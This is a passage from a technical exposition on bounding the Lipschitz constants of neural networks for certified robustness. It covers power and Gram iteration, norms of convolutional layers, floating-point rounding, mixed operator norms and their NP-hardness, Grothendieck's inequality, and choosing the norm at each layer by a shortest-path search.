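An estimate that has stopped changing can still be well below the true norm. If the same calculation starts in the direction $(1,1000)$, the first three estimates all round to 1.000. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a more careful rule, which stops when $\|W^\top Wv-s^2v\|_2$ falls below a tolerance. Here that quantity is about 0.003 at the start, so a tolerance of 0.01 would accept a norm of 1, half the true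 value. A small residual means that $s^2$ is close to an eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, but not necessarily the largest. A random start is unlikely to be this bad, but a certificate should not depend on the choice of start.

Small errors also accumulate in the product. If the norm estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, the product is almost 10% too low, and the certified radius is about 11% too large.

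Leino and colleagues' certifier uses power iteration to calculate its bounds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) compares it with a certifier that approaches the spectral norm from above. On a network for MNIST's handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues' certifier certified 95.76% of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, and the newer one certified 95.74%. The difference is tiny, so power iteration does little harm on an ordinary network if it has run long enough.

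Tobler and colleagues also found a serious error for layers with small weights. To avoid dividing by zero, the older code added $10^{-9}$ to the length of each vector before scaling by it. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, $W^\top W$ is $10^{-10}$, which is smaller than the added term, and the code returned $9.43\times10^{-6}$, below the true norm. To exploit this, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This leaves the function essentially the same, but the code certified 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The cause was a programming error rather than a flaw in power iteration, but nothing in the output revealed it.

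### Upper bounds on the spectral norm

Two upper bounds need only one pass over the weights. The first is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

$$\|W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}\ \ge\ \sigma_1.$$

The Frobenius norm, used as an upper bound on a layer's spectral norm, is exact when only one singular value is nonzero. When the layer has $r$ nonzero singular values and they are all equal, the bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt r$.

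The second is the case $p=2$ of the bound above, $\sqrt{\|W\|_1\|W\|_\infty}$. There is a short proof that also yields a tighter bound. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $W^\top W$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\sigma_1^2$. Then $\sigma_1^2\|v\|_\infty=\|W^\top Wv\|_\infty\le\|W^\top W\|_\infty\|v\|_\infty$. Since the row sums of $W^\top$ are the column sums of $W$,

$$\sigma_1^2\le\|W^\top W\|_\infty\le\|W^\top\|_\infty\|W\|_\infty=\|W\|_1\|W\|_\infty.$$

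For $W_1$ in the example network, the Frobenius norm and $\sqrt{\|W_1\|_1\|W_1\|_\infty}$ both equal 2, while the spectral norm is $\sqrt2$. Using 2 instead of $\sqrt2$ would raise the network's ℓ2 product bound from 2 to 2.83. The matrix $W_1^\top W_1$ has 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $\sqrt{\|W_1^\top W_1\|_\infty}$ gives exactly $\sqrt2$. Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets the opposite signs in the rows of $W_1$ cancel.

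*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) also replaces a largest eigenvalue with absolute row sums, to save computation on very large networks. Its bound is more elaborate than the layer product.

Repeated squaring tightens these bounds as far as one likes. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced the method, which starts from $A_0=W$ and computes $A_k=A_{k-1}^\top A_{k-1}$. Each step squares every singular value, so $A_n$ has spectral norm $\sigma_1^{2^n}$. Taking the Frobenius norm of $A_n$ and then $n$ square roots gives

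$$\|W\|_2\le\|A_n\|_F^{1/2^n}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{2^{n+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{n+1}}.$$

As the exponent grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum. If $r$ singular values are nonzero, the bound is too large by a factor of at most $r^{1/2^{n+1}}$. For $r=512$, that factor is 22.6 before any squaring, 1.48 after three squarings, 1.05 after six and 1.0008 after twelve. For $W_1$, the bound falls from 2 to 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48 over the first three squarings. Stopping early gives a looser bound, but it is still valid.

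Gram iteration is fast because it repeatedly squares a matrix. Twelve steps raise $W^\top W$ to the power 2,048, which would take power iteration 2,048 passes. But each step multiplies two matrices, whereas power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector.

The numbers also grow quickly. If $\sigma_1=10$, twelve squarings reach $10^{4096}$, far above the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about $10^{308}$. Implementations therefore divide each $A_k$ by a scale factor and multiply the factors back in at the end, because without them the result is no longer an upper bound.

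*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the method converges with any matrix norm, not just the Frobenius norm, and that every step gives an upper bound if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. The bound $\sqrt{\|W^\top W\|_\infty}$ is the first step of the method with the matrix norm induced by ℓ∞.

These refinements matter on trained networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that the two one-pass bounds overestimate each hidden layer's spectral norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over the layers, the overestimate is a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$, which is too large to certify any input. Factors of 4 to 16 per layer are expected when many singular values are nearly equal. For example, a 256 × 256 rotation matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius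 norm 16.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides small $k\times k$ kernels over an image. Let $F_{ij}$ hold the $k^2$ weights that connect input channel $j$ to output channel $i$, and let $\|F_{ij}\|_1$ be the sum of their absolute values. The layer's full matrix $W$ has one row for every pixel of every output channel, so it is very large, but it repeats the same few weights.

The row of $W$ for a pixel in output channel $i$ contains every weight of that channel once. The column for a pixel in input channel $j$ contains every weight that reads from that channel once. The row-sum and column-sum proofs then give the formulas in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*:

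$$\|W\|_\infty=\max_i\sum_j\|F_{ij}\|_1,\qquad \|W\|_1=\max_j\sum_i\|F_{ij}\|_1.$$

The paper derives the formulas for circular padding, where a kernel that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. Most networks pad with zeros or not at all, and many move the kernel by a stride of more than one pixel. In these cases, some rows or columns of the layer's matrix are missing weights. The formulas remain valid upper bounds, and they are still exact if at least one row (for ℓ∞) or one column (for ℓ1) is complete in each channel.

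| Layer with a $k\times k$ kernel | ℓ∞ formula | ℓ1 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Circular padding, stride 1 | exact if the image is at least $k\times k$ | the same |
| Zero padding that keeps the image size, stride 1 | exact if the image is at least $k\times k$ | the same |
| No padding, stride 1 | exact | exact if the image is at least $(2k-1)\times(2k-1)$ |
| Stride above 1 | exact if one kernel position lies wholly inside the image | generally only an upper bound for $k>1$ |

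Stride removes outputs, which affects the two norms differently. Each remaining output uses the same kernel weights as before, but each input pixel is now multiplied by only some of them. For example, with a 2 × 2 kernel of ones and stride 2, each output sums four pixels, so the ℓ∞ norm is 4, as the formula gives. Each input pixel contributes to only one output, so the true ℓ1 norm is 1, but the formula gives 4. The exact ℓ1 norm for stride $s$ on a large enough image can be found by sorting the kernel positions into $s^2$ groups by the remainders of their row and column numbers when divided by $s$. For each input channel, the absolute values of the weights in each group are added up, and the norm is the largest total over all groups and input channels.

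The spectral norm has no formula of this kind. It generally differs from the spectral norm of the matrix $U$ obtained by reshaping the kernel to have one row per output channel and one column per weight in that row. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* criticises earlier work for using the norm of $U$ instead. For a single 3 × 3 kernel of ones, $U$ is a row of nine ones with norm 3. With circular padding, the layer's true norm is 9, which it reaches on a constant image by multiplying every pixel by 9.

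Multiplying $\|U\|_2$ by $k$ gives a valid upper bound on $\|W\|_2$. The layer multiplies $U$ by the patch of input under each kernel position. Each pixel lies in at most $k^2$ patches, so the squared ℓ2 lengths of all the patches add up to at most $k^2\|x\|_2^2$. Therefore $\|W\|_2\le k\|U\|_2$, and this bound is exact in the example. The ℓ∞ norm needs no correction, because the absolute row sums of $U$ are the sums in the formula above.

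Fourier methods give the exact spectral norm for circular padding. With a single channel and stride 1, the discrete Fourier transform turns the convolution into multiplication by one number per frequency, and the spectral norm is the largest absolute value of those numbers. For example, the matrix of the one-dimensional kernel $(1,1,-1)$ has absolute row and column sums of 3. At frequency $\theta$ the multiplier has absolute value $\sqrt{1+4\sin^2\theta}$, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ if the signal's length is a multiple of 4. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a number, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value over all frequencies.

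With zero padding, the Fourier value is only an approximation of the layer's norm and may be too low or too high. Runkel and colleagues obtain an upper bound for depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, by computing the transform for an image enlarged by the width of the padding. A zero-padded convolution is equivalent to adding a border of zeros to the image, applying a circular convolution, and keeping only the central outputs. Neither adding zeros nor discarding outputs can increase a vector's ℓ2 norm, so the norm of the circular convolution on the larger image is an upper bound. The argument also works with several channels. The bound still holds for larger strides, but it is looser because the layer discards more outputs.

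Power iteration works unchanged with any padding and stride, because multiplying by $W$ is an ordinary forward convolution and multiplying by $W^\top$ is the transposed convolution that deep learning libraries already use to compute gradients. The estimate is still a lower bound on the layer's norm.

### Pooling and residual connections

Average pooling is linear, so the same formulas apply. Pintore and Després write out the matrix for 2 × 2 windows that move one pixel at a time over a 3 × 3 image. Each of its four rows contains four entries of 1/4, so the ℓ∞ norm is 1. The centre pixel belongs to all four windows, so the largest column sum, which is the ℓ1 norm, is also 1. The spectral norm is therefore at most $\sqrt{1\times1}=1$, and is actually 0.75.

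Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every ℓp norm, which is correct if the windows do not overlap. But with the overlapping windows of the previous example, raising the centre pixel of an all-zero image to 1 raises all four outputs from 0 to 1, a change of 4 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. If each pixel lies in at most $t$ windows, the Lipschitz constant is at most $t$ in ℓ1, $\sqrt t$ in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

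A residual block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a few layers. By the triangle inequality, its Lipschitz constant is at most $1+L(g)$ in any norm, so 1 plus the product bound for $g$ is a valid factor for the block.

### What each norm costs

The table below gives the number of arithmetic operations for two layers. The dense layer maps the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 hidden units. The convolutional layer has 128 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels, and is applied to 32 × 32 images with stride 1. The first row lists additions, and the other rows list multiply-add pairs.

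| Calculation | Dense layer | Convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm | 1.6 million | 0.15 million |
| ℓ2 by 100 passes of power iteration | 315 million | 30 billion |
| ℓ2 by 12 steps of Gram iteration | 2.3 billion | 26 billion, on complex numbers |

For the convolutional layer, the sums use only the 147,456 kernel weights, regardless of image size. Power iteration applies the kernel at all 1,024 positions, twice in each iteration. The Gram figure assumes circular padding and covers a separate 128 × 128 matrix for each of the 1,024 frequencies.

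The dense figure for Gram iteration, about 2.3 billion operations, assumes that the iteration starts from $WW^\top$, which is 512 × 512 here, rather than $W^\top W$, which is 3,072 × 3,072. The two matrices have the same largest eigenvalue, but starting from the larger one would take about 324 billion operations. Murray reports that using the smaller matrix cut the calculation from minutes to seconds for a layer of this size.

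Papers differ on how much power iteration adds to training time. Runkel and colleagues write that it multiplies training time by almost the number of passes, while *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* predicts only a small increase in most cases. Batch size explains much of the difference. Power iteration sends a single vector through the layer, so with 128 images per training step, one pass adds under 2% to the layer's forward computation. With one or two images per step, as is common for three-dimensional medical scans, one pass adds as much work as processing the images. Starting from the previous step's vector reduces the number of passes needed, but requires storing a vector as large as the layer's input.

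For a certificate computed only once, even 30 billion operations are little work for a modern graphics processor. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms take less computation, which matters most when the norms must be recalculated at every training step or the arithmetic must be rigorous.

### Rounding error

The row-sum and column-sum formulas are exact in real arithmetic, but floating-point addition rounds. Adding $n$ nonnegative numbers gives a relative error of at most about $nu$, where $u$ is roughly $6\times10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $1.1\times10^{-16}$ in 64-bit. For a row of 3,072 weights, this limit is about 0.02% in 32-bit arithmetic and $3.4\times10^{-13}$ in 64-bit. The computed sum can be too low or too high. For a row of this length, adding in 64-bit arithmetic and multiplying the result by $1+10^{-12}$ gives a guaranteed upper bound. Stored weights are rational numbers, so exact rational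 arithmetic can compute the sum without error.

A spectral norm is usually irrational (for $W_1$ it is $\sqrt2$), so a finite calculation with fractions cannot give it exactly. The best it can give is a number provably at least as large as the true norm and very close to it.

Tobler and colleagues built a certifier that meets this standard. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. The certifier runs Gram iteration in exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it truncates every entry to 16 decimal places after each step and adds the Frobenius norm of the discarded part to the bound. It also uses upper bounds for square roots. The proof covers the code itself, with a few standard facts about norms taken as axioms.

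Bounding the norms with exact fractions was slow, taking 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray later ran the matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven bound on their rounding error. The CIFAR-10 calculation then took 19.5 seconds, and each layer's bound was within a relative difference of $3.5\times10^{-11}$ of the exact-fraction bound. Murray checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it is not verified.

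Rounding also occurs when the network runs, and even an exact Lipschitz constant does not account for it. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to outputs that differ by a fixed amount, so the network as executed has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray looked for certified inputs that the 32-bit network misclassified after a permitted change. On three normally trained networks, Murray found such cases only at radii of around $10^{-6}$ or less. Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Biases do not enter the product bound, so the certificates hardly changed, but the large intermediate values amplified the rounding errors. Of the 9,549 test images certified at radius 0.3, at least 24 had false certificates.

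The remedy is to subtract a bound on the network's own rounding error from the score margin before certifying. On the normal MNIST network, this lowered the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the share from 46.1% to 18.9%, and extra measurements with a 64-bit copy of the network raised it to 33.0%.

Both certifiers work in ℓ2. Murray leaves to future work an ℓ∞ version that would use row sums instead of spectral norms. That version would not need Gram iteration, but it would still have to account for rounding in the network.

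## Using different norms at different layers

A bound for ℓ∞ input changes does not have to use row sums at every layer. Only the input and output norms are fixed in advance, so we can measure each hidden layer in whichever norm gives the smallest product. This requires mixed norms, which measure a matrix's input and output differently:

$$\|W\|_{p\to q}=\max_{v\neq0}\frac{\|Wv\|_q}{\|v\|_p}.$$

Let $p_0$ be the input norm, $p_m$ the output norm and $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ the norms chosen for the hidden layers. Take two inputs that differ by $\delta$. After the first weight matrix their difference has $\ell_{p_1}$ length at most $\|W_1\|_{p_0\to p_1}\|\delta\|_{p_0}$. ReLU cannot increase that length. The second matrix then receives a difference of known $\ell_{p_1}$ length, so the factor it contributes is $\|W_2\|_{p_1\to p_2}$. Continuing to the output gives

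$$L(f)\le\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_{p_{i-1}\to p_i}.$$

If all the norms are the same, this is the ordinary product bound, which uses the inequality $\|AB\|\le\|A\|\,\|B\|$. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) derives this inequality for operator norms.

The output norm of each layer must match the input norm of the next. Consider $f(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ with $d$ inputs, where $W_1$ is the identity and the output row is all ones. The row-sum norm of the identity and the column-sum norm of the output row are both 1, but their product is not a valid ℓ∞ bound. If every input is positive and rises by 0.1, the output rises by $0.1d$, so the true ℓ∞ constant is $d$. The product fails because the row-sum norm limits the largest change in any hidden unit, while the column-sum norm limits the output change only relative to the total change over all hidden units.

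Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bound a network's error on new data using an even more general chain, in which the norm can change at the activation as well as at the weight matrix. For ReLU this cannot improve the bound. Switching from ℓp to ℓq at the activation multiplies the bound by $\|I\|_{p\to q}$, where $I$ is the identity, and making the switch at the preceding weight matrix instead never gives a larger bound, since $\|W\|_{r\to q}\le\|W\|_{r\to p}\|I\|_{p\to q}$. Bartlett and colleagues use ℓ2 at every layer in their main theorem and leave other choices to future work.

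### The nine norms

A matrix has nine operator norms when the input and output norms can each be ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Lewis (2010), in *A top nine list*, gives explicit formulas for all nine and examines how much computation they require. Let $W$ have $n$ columns, one per input, and $k$ rows, one per output.

If the input norm is ℓ1, the triangle-inequality argument for column sums works with any output norm, so $\|W\|_{1\to q}$ is the largest ℓq norm of a column. If the output norm is ℓ∞, we can maximize each output separately. Each output is a row multiplied by $v$, so $\|W\|_{p\to\infty}$ is the largest norm of a row in the dual of ℓp. *Nuclear Norm of Higher-Order Tensors* (2014) describes both formulas as well known. Together they cover five of the nine norms, and the spectral norm is a sixth that we can compute efficiently.

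The other three norms are maxima over sign vectors, whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. When the input norm is ℓ∞, $v$ ranges over a cube, and $\|Wv\|_q$ reaches its maximum at a corner because it is convex in $v$. The 2→1 norm has the same form after transposing the matrix. The norm $\|Wv\|_1$ is the largest value of $s^\top Wv$ over sign vectors $s$, and for a given $s$ the maximum over $v$ of ℓ2 length 1 is $\|W^\top s\|_2$, so $\|W\|_{2\to1}=\|W^\top\|_{\infty\to2}$.

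The last column of the table applies each formula to $W_1$ from the example network, with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

| Norm | Formula | Cost | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | largest absolute column sum | one pass | 2 |
| 1→2 | largest ℓ2 length of a column | one pass | 1.41 |
| 1→∞ | largest absolute entry | one pass | 1 |
| 2→∞ | largest ℓ2 length of a row | one pass | 1.41 |
| ∞→∞ | largest absolute row sum | one pass | 2 |
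| 2→2 | largest singular value | iterative | 1.41 |
| 2→1 | largest $\lVert W^\top s\rVert_2$ over sign vectors $s$ | hard | 2 |
| ∞→2 | largest $\lVert Wv\rVert_2$ over sign vectors $v$ | hard | 2 |
| ∞→1 | largest $\lVert Wv\rVert_1$ over sign vectors $v$ | hard | 2 |

The one-pass formulas also apply to convolutional layers. With stride 1 and circular padding, the 2→∞ norm is the largest Euclidean norm of any output channel's weights, and the 1→∞ norm is the largest absolute weight. A single 3 × 3 kernel of ones has a 2→∞ norm of 3, compared with 9 for both the spectral norm and the row-sum norm.

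### Why three of the norms are hard

A layer with 3,072 inputs has $2^{3072}$ sign vectors, or about $10^{925}$, so trying them all is impossible. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* describes the task as a "Longest Vector" problem, which is to choose a plus or minus sign for each column of the matrix so that the signed columns add up to the longest possible vector. Changing the sign of one column can change which signs are best for the others.

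An efficient method for computing the ∞→1, ∞→2 or 2→1 norm is unlikely to exist, as a short reduction from Max-Cut shows. Max-Cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible join the groups. Suppose $W$ has one column per vertex and one row per edge, with $+1$ and $-1$ in the columns of the edge's two ends and zeros elsewhere. A sign vector $v$ divides the vertices into two groups, and each entry of $Wv$ is $\pm2$ if its edge joins the groups and 0 if it does not. If $c$ edges join the groups, $\|Wv\|_1=2c$ and $\|Wv\|_2=2\sqrt c$. Computing the ∞→1 or ∞→2 norm of $W$ therefore solves Max-Cut, as does computing the 2→1 norm of $W^\top$.

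*Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* credits Rohn with the first hardness proof for ∞→1 and Steinberg with a proof for every p→q norm with $p>q$. The paper also shows that for every rational $p\ge1$, the ∞→p norm is NP-hard even to approximate within some small fixed relative error.

Norms other than ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ add little that we can compute. In *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*, Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the p→q norm is hard to approximate even within large factors when $p<q$ and both lie strictly between 1 and 2, or both are finite and above 2. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) describes a power method that Boyd proposed in 1974 for general mixed norms, but the method has no rigorous guarantee for matrices with entries of both signs. Like power iteration for the spectral norm,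 it can only give an estimate at or below the true norm, so it can't certify an upper bound.

### Cheap upper bounds

The conversion inequalities give one set of bounds. If every input coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value, the input's ℓ2 length is at most $\sqrt n$, so $\|W\|_{\infty\to2}\le\sqrt n\,\|W\|_2$. Ignoring the signs of the weights gives another set. For the same inputs, output $i$ is at most, in absolute value, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in row $i$, so the output's ℓ2 length is at most the ℓ2 length of the vector of these sums.

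| Norm | Bound from the spectral norm | Bound from absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| ∞→2 | $\sqrt n\,\lVert W\rVert_2$ | ℓ2 length of the list of absolute row sums |
| 2→1 | $\sqrt k\,\lVert W\rVert_2$ | ℓ2 length of the list of absolute column sums |
| ∞→1 | $\sqrt{nk}\,\lVert W\rVert_2$ | sum of all absolute entries |

Either bound can be the smaller. For $W_1$, the spectral bound on the ∞→2 norm is exact at 2, while the row sums give 2.83. For a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1, 1 and 1, the row sums are exact at 10.1, while the spectral bound is 20 because it is computed as if all four inputs could be stretched by 10. Both bounds take little computation once the spectral norm is available, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

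The factor $\sqrt n$ is large for convolutional layers, where $n$ counts every pixel of every channel. For 128 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, the factor is 362.

### The example network with ℓ∞ input changes

The example network has the output row $w_2=(1,-1)$. Its norm as a map from the hidden layer to a single number is its dual norm, which is 2 if the hidden layer uses ℓ∞, 1.41 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. Multiplying by the mixed norms of $W_1$ gives a bound for every combination of input and hidden norm:

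| Input norm | Hidden ℓ∞ | Hidden ℓ2 | Hidden ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1.41 = 2.83 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 × 2 = 2.83 | 1.41 × 1.41 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| ℓ1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.41 × 1.41 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The true constant is 2 for every input norm. With ℓ∞ inputs, measuring the hidden layer in ℓ1 instead of ℓ∞ lowers the bound to exactly this value. The row-sum product allows both hidden units to change by 2 at once, because each can do so separately. But they can't do so together, since $x_1+x_2$ changes by 2 only if both inputs move in the same direction, and $x_1-x_2$ only if they move in opposite directions. The ∞→1 norm is the largest total change in the two hidden units, which is 2.

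Here we can compute the ∞→1 norm by checking only four sign vectors. In a large network we would have to replace it with an upper bound, which could erase the improvement over hidden ℓ2. The easily computed upper bounds on $\|W_1\|_{\infty\to1}$ are 2.83 and 4. Even with the smaller one, the hidden-ℓ1 bound would become 2.83, no better than with hidden ℓ2.

No choice of hidden norms improves the bound for the absolute-value network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its first matrix is a single column with entries 1 and −1, whose norm is 1, 1.41 or 2 when the hidden layer uses ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1, respectively. The output row's norm is 2, 1.41 or 1 in the same order, so the product is always 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

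This failure follows from the derivation of the bound, which uses only the fact that the activation never enlarges a coordinate of the difference. The same argument covers hidden units whose slope is anywhere from −1 to 1. Every choice of hidden norms must therefore satisfy

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_{p_{i-1}\to p_i}\ \ge\ \max_{S_1,\dots,S_{m-1}}\|W_m\,S_{m-1}\cdots S_1\,W_1\|_{p_0\to p_m},$$

where each $S_r$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $+1$ or $-1$. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value in the absolute-value network, the function becomes $|x|+|-x|=2|x|$, which really does have constant 2. To obtain a bound below 2 from the same weights, a method has to use the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative.

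### The formal constant and Grothendieck's inequality

For ℓ∞ inputs and one hidden layer, the formal Lipschitz constant is close to the ∞→1 norm of a matrix. Let the network be $f(x)=u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ with $k$ hidden units, and let $A=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(u)$. Column $i$ of $A$ is the gradient that hidden unit $i$ contributes when it is on. If $y$ lists which units are on, the gradient of the network is $Ay$, and its dual norm is ℓ1. As Wang and colleagues observe, the formal constant and the mixed norm then differ only in the values that the hidden units can take:

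$$K(f)=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}^k}\|Ay\|_1,\qquad \|A\|_{\infty\to1}=\max_{s\in\{-1,1\}^k}\|As\|_1.$$

The formal constant is at most the mixed norm and at least half of it. The upper bound holds because the cube with 0/1 corners lies inside the cube with ±1 corners. For the lower bound, any sign vector $s$ can be written as $s=a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the 0/1 vectors marking its positive and negative entries, so $\|As\|_1\le\|Aa\|_1+\|Ab\|_1\le2K(f)$. The example network attains the upper bound, since its formal constant and mixed norm are both 2. The absolute-value network attains the lower bound, with a formal constant of 1 and a mixed norm of 2.

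The mixed norm of $A$ is also the smallest value that any hidden norm could give here, by the inequality for sign matrices above. If all the output weights have the same absolute value, as in the example network, measuring the hidden layer in ℓ1 gives exactly this value. An accurate calculation of the formal constant could still be lower by a factor of up to 2.

Wang and colleagues rewrite the formal constant exactly as a mixed norm. Substituting $y=(\mathbf 1+s)/2$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, gives $Ay=\tfrac12(As+A\mathbf 1)$, so

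$$K(f)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\,[\,A\;\;A\mathbf 1\,]\,\big\|_{\infty\to1}.$$

The added column $A\mathbf 1$ has its own sign, but we can take it to be $+1$ because flipping all the signs at once leaves the ℓ1 norm unchanged. For the example network, the enlarged matrix has rows $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$. Its ∞→1 norm is 4, and the formal constant is half of that, 2.

Although the ∞→1 norm is hard to compute, it has an upper bound of guaranteed quality. For any matrix $B$,

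$$\|B\|_{\infty\to1}=\max_{s_i,\,t_j\in\{-1,1\}}\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}\,s_it_j.$$

We can replace every sign with a vector of ℓ2 length 1, in a space of any dimension, and every product $s_it_j$ with the inner product of the corresponding vectors. Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so the new problem includes all the old solutions and its maximum can't be lower. The new problem is a semidefinite program, which maximises a linear function of a matrix whose eigenvalues must be nonnegative. Algorithms can solve such programs to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

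By Grothendieck's inequality, from 1956, the relaxed maximum is at most a constant $K_G$ times the true one, whatever the size or entries of the matrix. Nobody knows the exact value of $K_G$, but it is below 1.783. If the semidefinite program for a network returns 10, its formal ℓ∞ constant is therefore between 5.6 and 10. The guarantee does not extend to the true Lipschitz constant, which can be far lower.

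A much better guarantee in polynomial time is unlikely. According to Wang and colleagues, Raghavendra and Steurer proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate the ∞→1 norm within a factor smaller than $K_G$, assuming the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of certain constraint problems. For ℓ2 inputs, the formal constant resembles an ∞→2 norm, and the corresponding semidefinite program is within a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. Improving on that factor is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for one hidden layer, this ℓ2 program is the dual of LipSDP, a semidefinite method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. LipSDP starts from a quite different description of the network.

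They add that the problem can be much harder for ℓp inputs with $p<2$, but ℓ1 itself is an easy exception. Its dual norm is ℓ∞, so each coordinate of the gradient can be maximized separately. For input $j$, hidden unit $i$ contributes $u_iW_{ij}$ when it is on. The worst pattern turns on either all the units with positive contributions or all those with negative ones. Computing both sums for every input and keeping the largest absolute value gives the exact formal constant in one pass over the weights. In the example network, the contributions are $1$ and $-1$ for the first input and $1$ and $1$ for the second, so the constant is 2.

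With more hidden layers, the gradient contains products of on/off variables from different layers, and Grothendieck's inequality no longer applies. Wang and colleagues give a semidefinite bound for deeper networks, but without a guaranteed approximation factor. The relaxation can still bound a single ∞→1 norm in a longer product of norms, and the result is at most 1.783 times the true value of that norm. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, the unknown in the semidefinite program is a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, so solving it takes far more computation than a row sum.

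### Finding the best chain

A network with ten layers has nine hidden layers. With three norms available for each, there are $3^9=19{,}683$ possible chains. Trying them all is unnecessary because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_{p_{i-1}\to p_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\|W_i\|_{p_{i-1}\to p_i}.$$

Choosing the norms that give the smallest product bound is a shortest-path problem. The graph has one point for each combination of a layer and a norm, and a connection of length $\log\|W_i\|_{p\to q}$ from each norm $p$ at layer $i-1$ to each norm $q$ at layer $i$. Each path from input to output represents a choice of norms, and its length is the logarithm of the resulting bound. Lengths can be negative because an operator norm can be below 1, so Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't work in its usual form. But every connection leads forward, so processing the layers in order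 still finds the shortest path.

Let $B_i(q)$ be the smallest product over all chains that end in norm $q$ after layer $i$. Start with $B_0=1$ for the threat model's norm and infinity for the others, and compute

$$B_i(q)=\min_{p}\,B_{i-1}(p)\,\|W_i\|_{p\to q}.$$

For ten layers and a single output, this takes 78 matrix norms: three for the input layer, nine for each of the eight middle layers, and three for the output layer. If an exact norm is too hard to compute, any upper bound on it can be used instead, and the result is then the best bound available from those numbers.

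As an example, insert another copy of $W_1$ and another ReLU layer into the example network, so that

$$g(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)).$$

For ℓ∞ inputs the calculation goes as follows.

| Smallest product | Ending in ℓ∞ | Ending in ℓ2 | Ending in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first hidden layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the second hidden layer | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| After multiplying by the output row's norm | 4 | 4 | 4 |

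The best bound is 4, while row sums throughout give $2\times2\times2=8$. Several chains reach 4, including one that uses ℓ1 at the first hidden layer and ℓ∞ at the second, with factors 2, 1 and 2. The bound is exact because near the input $(1,0.5)$ the network computes $2x_1-2x_2$, whose ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 4. The easily computed spectral bounds are enough to find this value here, since a chain with ℓ2 at both hidden layers also gives $2\times1.41\times1.41=4$, and $\sqrt n\,\|W_1\|_2$ is exactly 2.

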